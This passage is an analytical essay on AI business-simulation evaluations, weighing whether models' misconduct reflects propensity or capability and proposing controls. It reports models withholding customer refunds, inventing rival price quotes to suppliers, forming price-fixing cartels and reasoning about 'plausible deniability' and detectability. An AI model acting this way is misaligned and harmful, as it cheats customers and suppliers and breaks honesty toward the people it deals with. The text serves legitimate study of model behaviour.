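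Even a refusal can be hard to classify. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, a digest of Andon Labs' findings, describes Fable 5 telling a competitor that it would not agree to fix prices, even though it planned to match the competitor's higher prices anyway. Counting agreements would miss this case, and counting high prices instead would include sellers who only follow the market.

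### An honest agent that earned more

GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena and treated customers and suppliers better. The rival prices it cited to suppliers were real, and it paid every refund, while Opus 4.7 paid none.

This comparison is good evidence of a difference in propensity. Both models received hundreds of refund requests, so they had similar opportunities. Paying a refund is simple, and Opus 4.7 must have known how to send money because it paid its suppliers. Forgetfulness doesn't explain the result either. If Opus 4.7 had meant to pay but forgotten nine times in ten, it would still have paid about 20 of 200 requests.

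GPT-5.5 won, so its honesty is hard to attribute to a lack of capability. It is also unlikely to have missed that it could get away without paying, given that it was the best trader in the market. Under this prompt, Opus 4.7 was therefore more inclined than GPT-5.5 to cheat customers and suppliers.

The evidence is weaker for the harder schemes. GPT-5.5 did not make a competitor dependent on its supplies, but doing well at ordinary trading doesn't prove that it could have. It might have been unable or unwilling to, or it might not have considered the scheme. Instructing GPT-5.5 to gain control of a rival's supplies would help to tell these explanations apart.

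The result also shows that a model can earn more without misconduct, and Fable 5 shows that misconduct doesn't guarantee success. Earnings are therefore a poor measure of either aggression or honesty. In supplier negotiations, bargaining skill and dishonesty are still hard to separate. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, but Opus 4.7 also invented rival quotes and Opus 4.8 did not. Some of the discount presumably came from the lies and some from better bargaining. Running both models against suppliers who ask for proof of any rival offer would show how much of the gap remains when lying doesn't work.

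### What the prompt asks for

The prompts encourage much of this behaviour. The single-player prompt tells the model that its bank balance is the only thing that counts and that it should "do what it takes to maximize profits". Anthropic isn't certain how much this language contributed, but warns developers to be more careful with Opus 4.6 than with earlier models when telling it to maximise one narrow measure.

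The models in an Arena run all get the same instructions, so the prompt alone can't explain why one pays refunds and another doesn't. But one model may interpret "do what it takes" as permission to lie, while another interprets it as an instruction to work hard within the usual rules.

The natural control keeps the profit target and adds a sentence requiring honest and lawful trading. If Opus 4.7 then paid its refunds, its earlier conduct would mostly have come from how it interpreted the assignment. If it still paid none, a developer could not rely on instructions to fix the problem. A second control would remove the threat of shutdown, since its effect cannot otherwise be separated from that of the profit target.

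### Few runs and many emails

In other business simulations run by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten (p ≈ 0.10 on a two-sided Fisher exact test). The same proportions in 24 runs of each model would lower the p-value to about 0.008, so settling the question would take fairly few more runs.

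The Arena result, in which Fable 5 started every cartel, comes from only five runs. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. If we ignore GPT-5.5 and assume that each run had one cartel and that every email was equally likely to have started it, the chance that Fable 5 would start all five is (6/7)⁵, or about 46 per cent.

Volume explains only part of the difference, since Andon Labs found that emails about coordination made up more than twice as large a share of Fable 5's messages as of Opus 4.8's. Combined with the sixfold difference in volume, Fable 5 sent at least twelve times as many of them. Whether to correct for volume is debatable. The extra emails are part of Fable 5's propensity to collude if it writes to competitors more often because it is looking for partners, but if it is just talkative, they gave it more opportunities to collude.

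### Training that changed both

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that training Opus 4.7 on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents inadvertently contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8, which behaved better but was easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

This supports the view that propensity changed, since lying to a supplier takes little skill. It also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the same training seems to have affected both capability and propensity. Opus 4.8 was a new release with other changes as well, and the system card includes no results for two models that differ only in this training. Business skill also does not have to bring dishonesty. GPT-5.5 had the skill but showed little dishonesty, and Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business ability while keeping the model honest.

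Opus 4.8's poor earnings were at least partly due to mistakes that had nothing to do with refusing to lie. It wired about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it sent more than $9,000 for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, where customers nearly always chose the cheapest option, it charged more than its competitors for a Coke and wrote about "premium positioning" when sales stopped.

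The effort setting made a large difference as well.

| Final balance, single-player test | High effort | Max effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

The gap between the models is $7,945 at maximum effort but only $2,184 at high effort. Andon Labs suspects that a memory problem explains the larger gap. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and when it reaches the limit it has to compress the earlier text, which loses detail. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 and had to compress its memory more than twice as often. If this is right, most of the gap at maximum effort came from lost detail, and honesty can account for at most part of the remaining $2,184.

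More reasoning therefore lowered Opus 4.8's earnings and raised Opus 4.7's. Measuring capability by earnings at maximum effort would greatly underestimate Opus 4.8, and could lead evaluators to wrongly attribute its good behaviour to incompetence.

### Whether lying in a simulation counts

Some people see nothing wrong with a model lying in these games, as long as it can tell games from reality. The experimenter told the models to win, and nobody lost real money. People bluff about rival offers in ordinary negotiations, and someone who plays Diplomacy well, a board game in which players make and break alliances, isn't therefore a dishonest person.

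The usual reply is that Diplomacy players have all agreed to a game in which lying is allowed. The vending prompt includes no such agreement. The agent is instructed to make a profit, as a real employee might be, and many people would refuse to cheat a customer called Bonnie even if they knew she was simulated. Real purchasing agents will also be instructed to get the best price, and if one wrongly decides that it is in a simulation, its mistake will harm real suppliers.

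The two sides disagree less about propensity than they seem to. Opus 4.7 plainly had a high propensity to withhold refunds in this simulation, and the dispute is about how far that carries over to real customers. A simulation can't settle this by itself, particularly when the models often recognise that they are in one.

The models' statements only partly support the idea that they were playing a game. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". But in one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later considered proposing it to a competitor as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It would not have needed such an excuse if it believed that real-world rules were suspended.

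Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even under pressure. Filing a false claim should take little more skill than inventing a quote, so it probably didn't refuse for lack of ability. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids dishonesty that is easy to detect, since a supplier can rarely check what a buyer says about a rival's prices. Another possibility is that its training contained many clear refusals to help with fraud and few about deceptive bargaining. Opus 4.8's behavior gives some support to the first explanation, because when it turned down a chance to collude, it tended to mention the risk of punishment rather than ethics. To test the two explanations, an experimenter could make false quotes easy to check in some runs and false insurance claims impossible to check in others. If Fable 5 then stopped inventing quotes and started filing false claims, its restraint would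 depend on the chance of getting caught.
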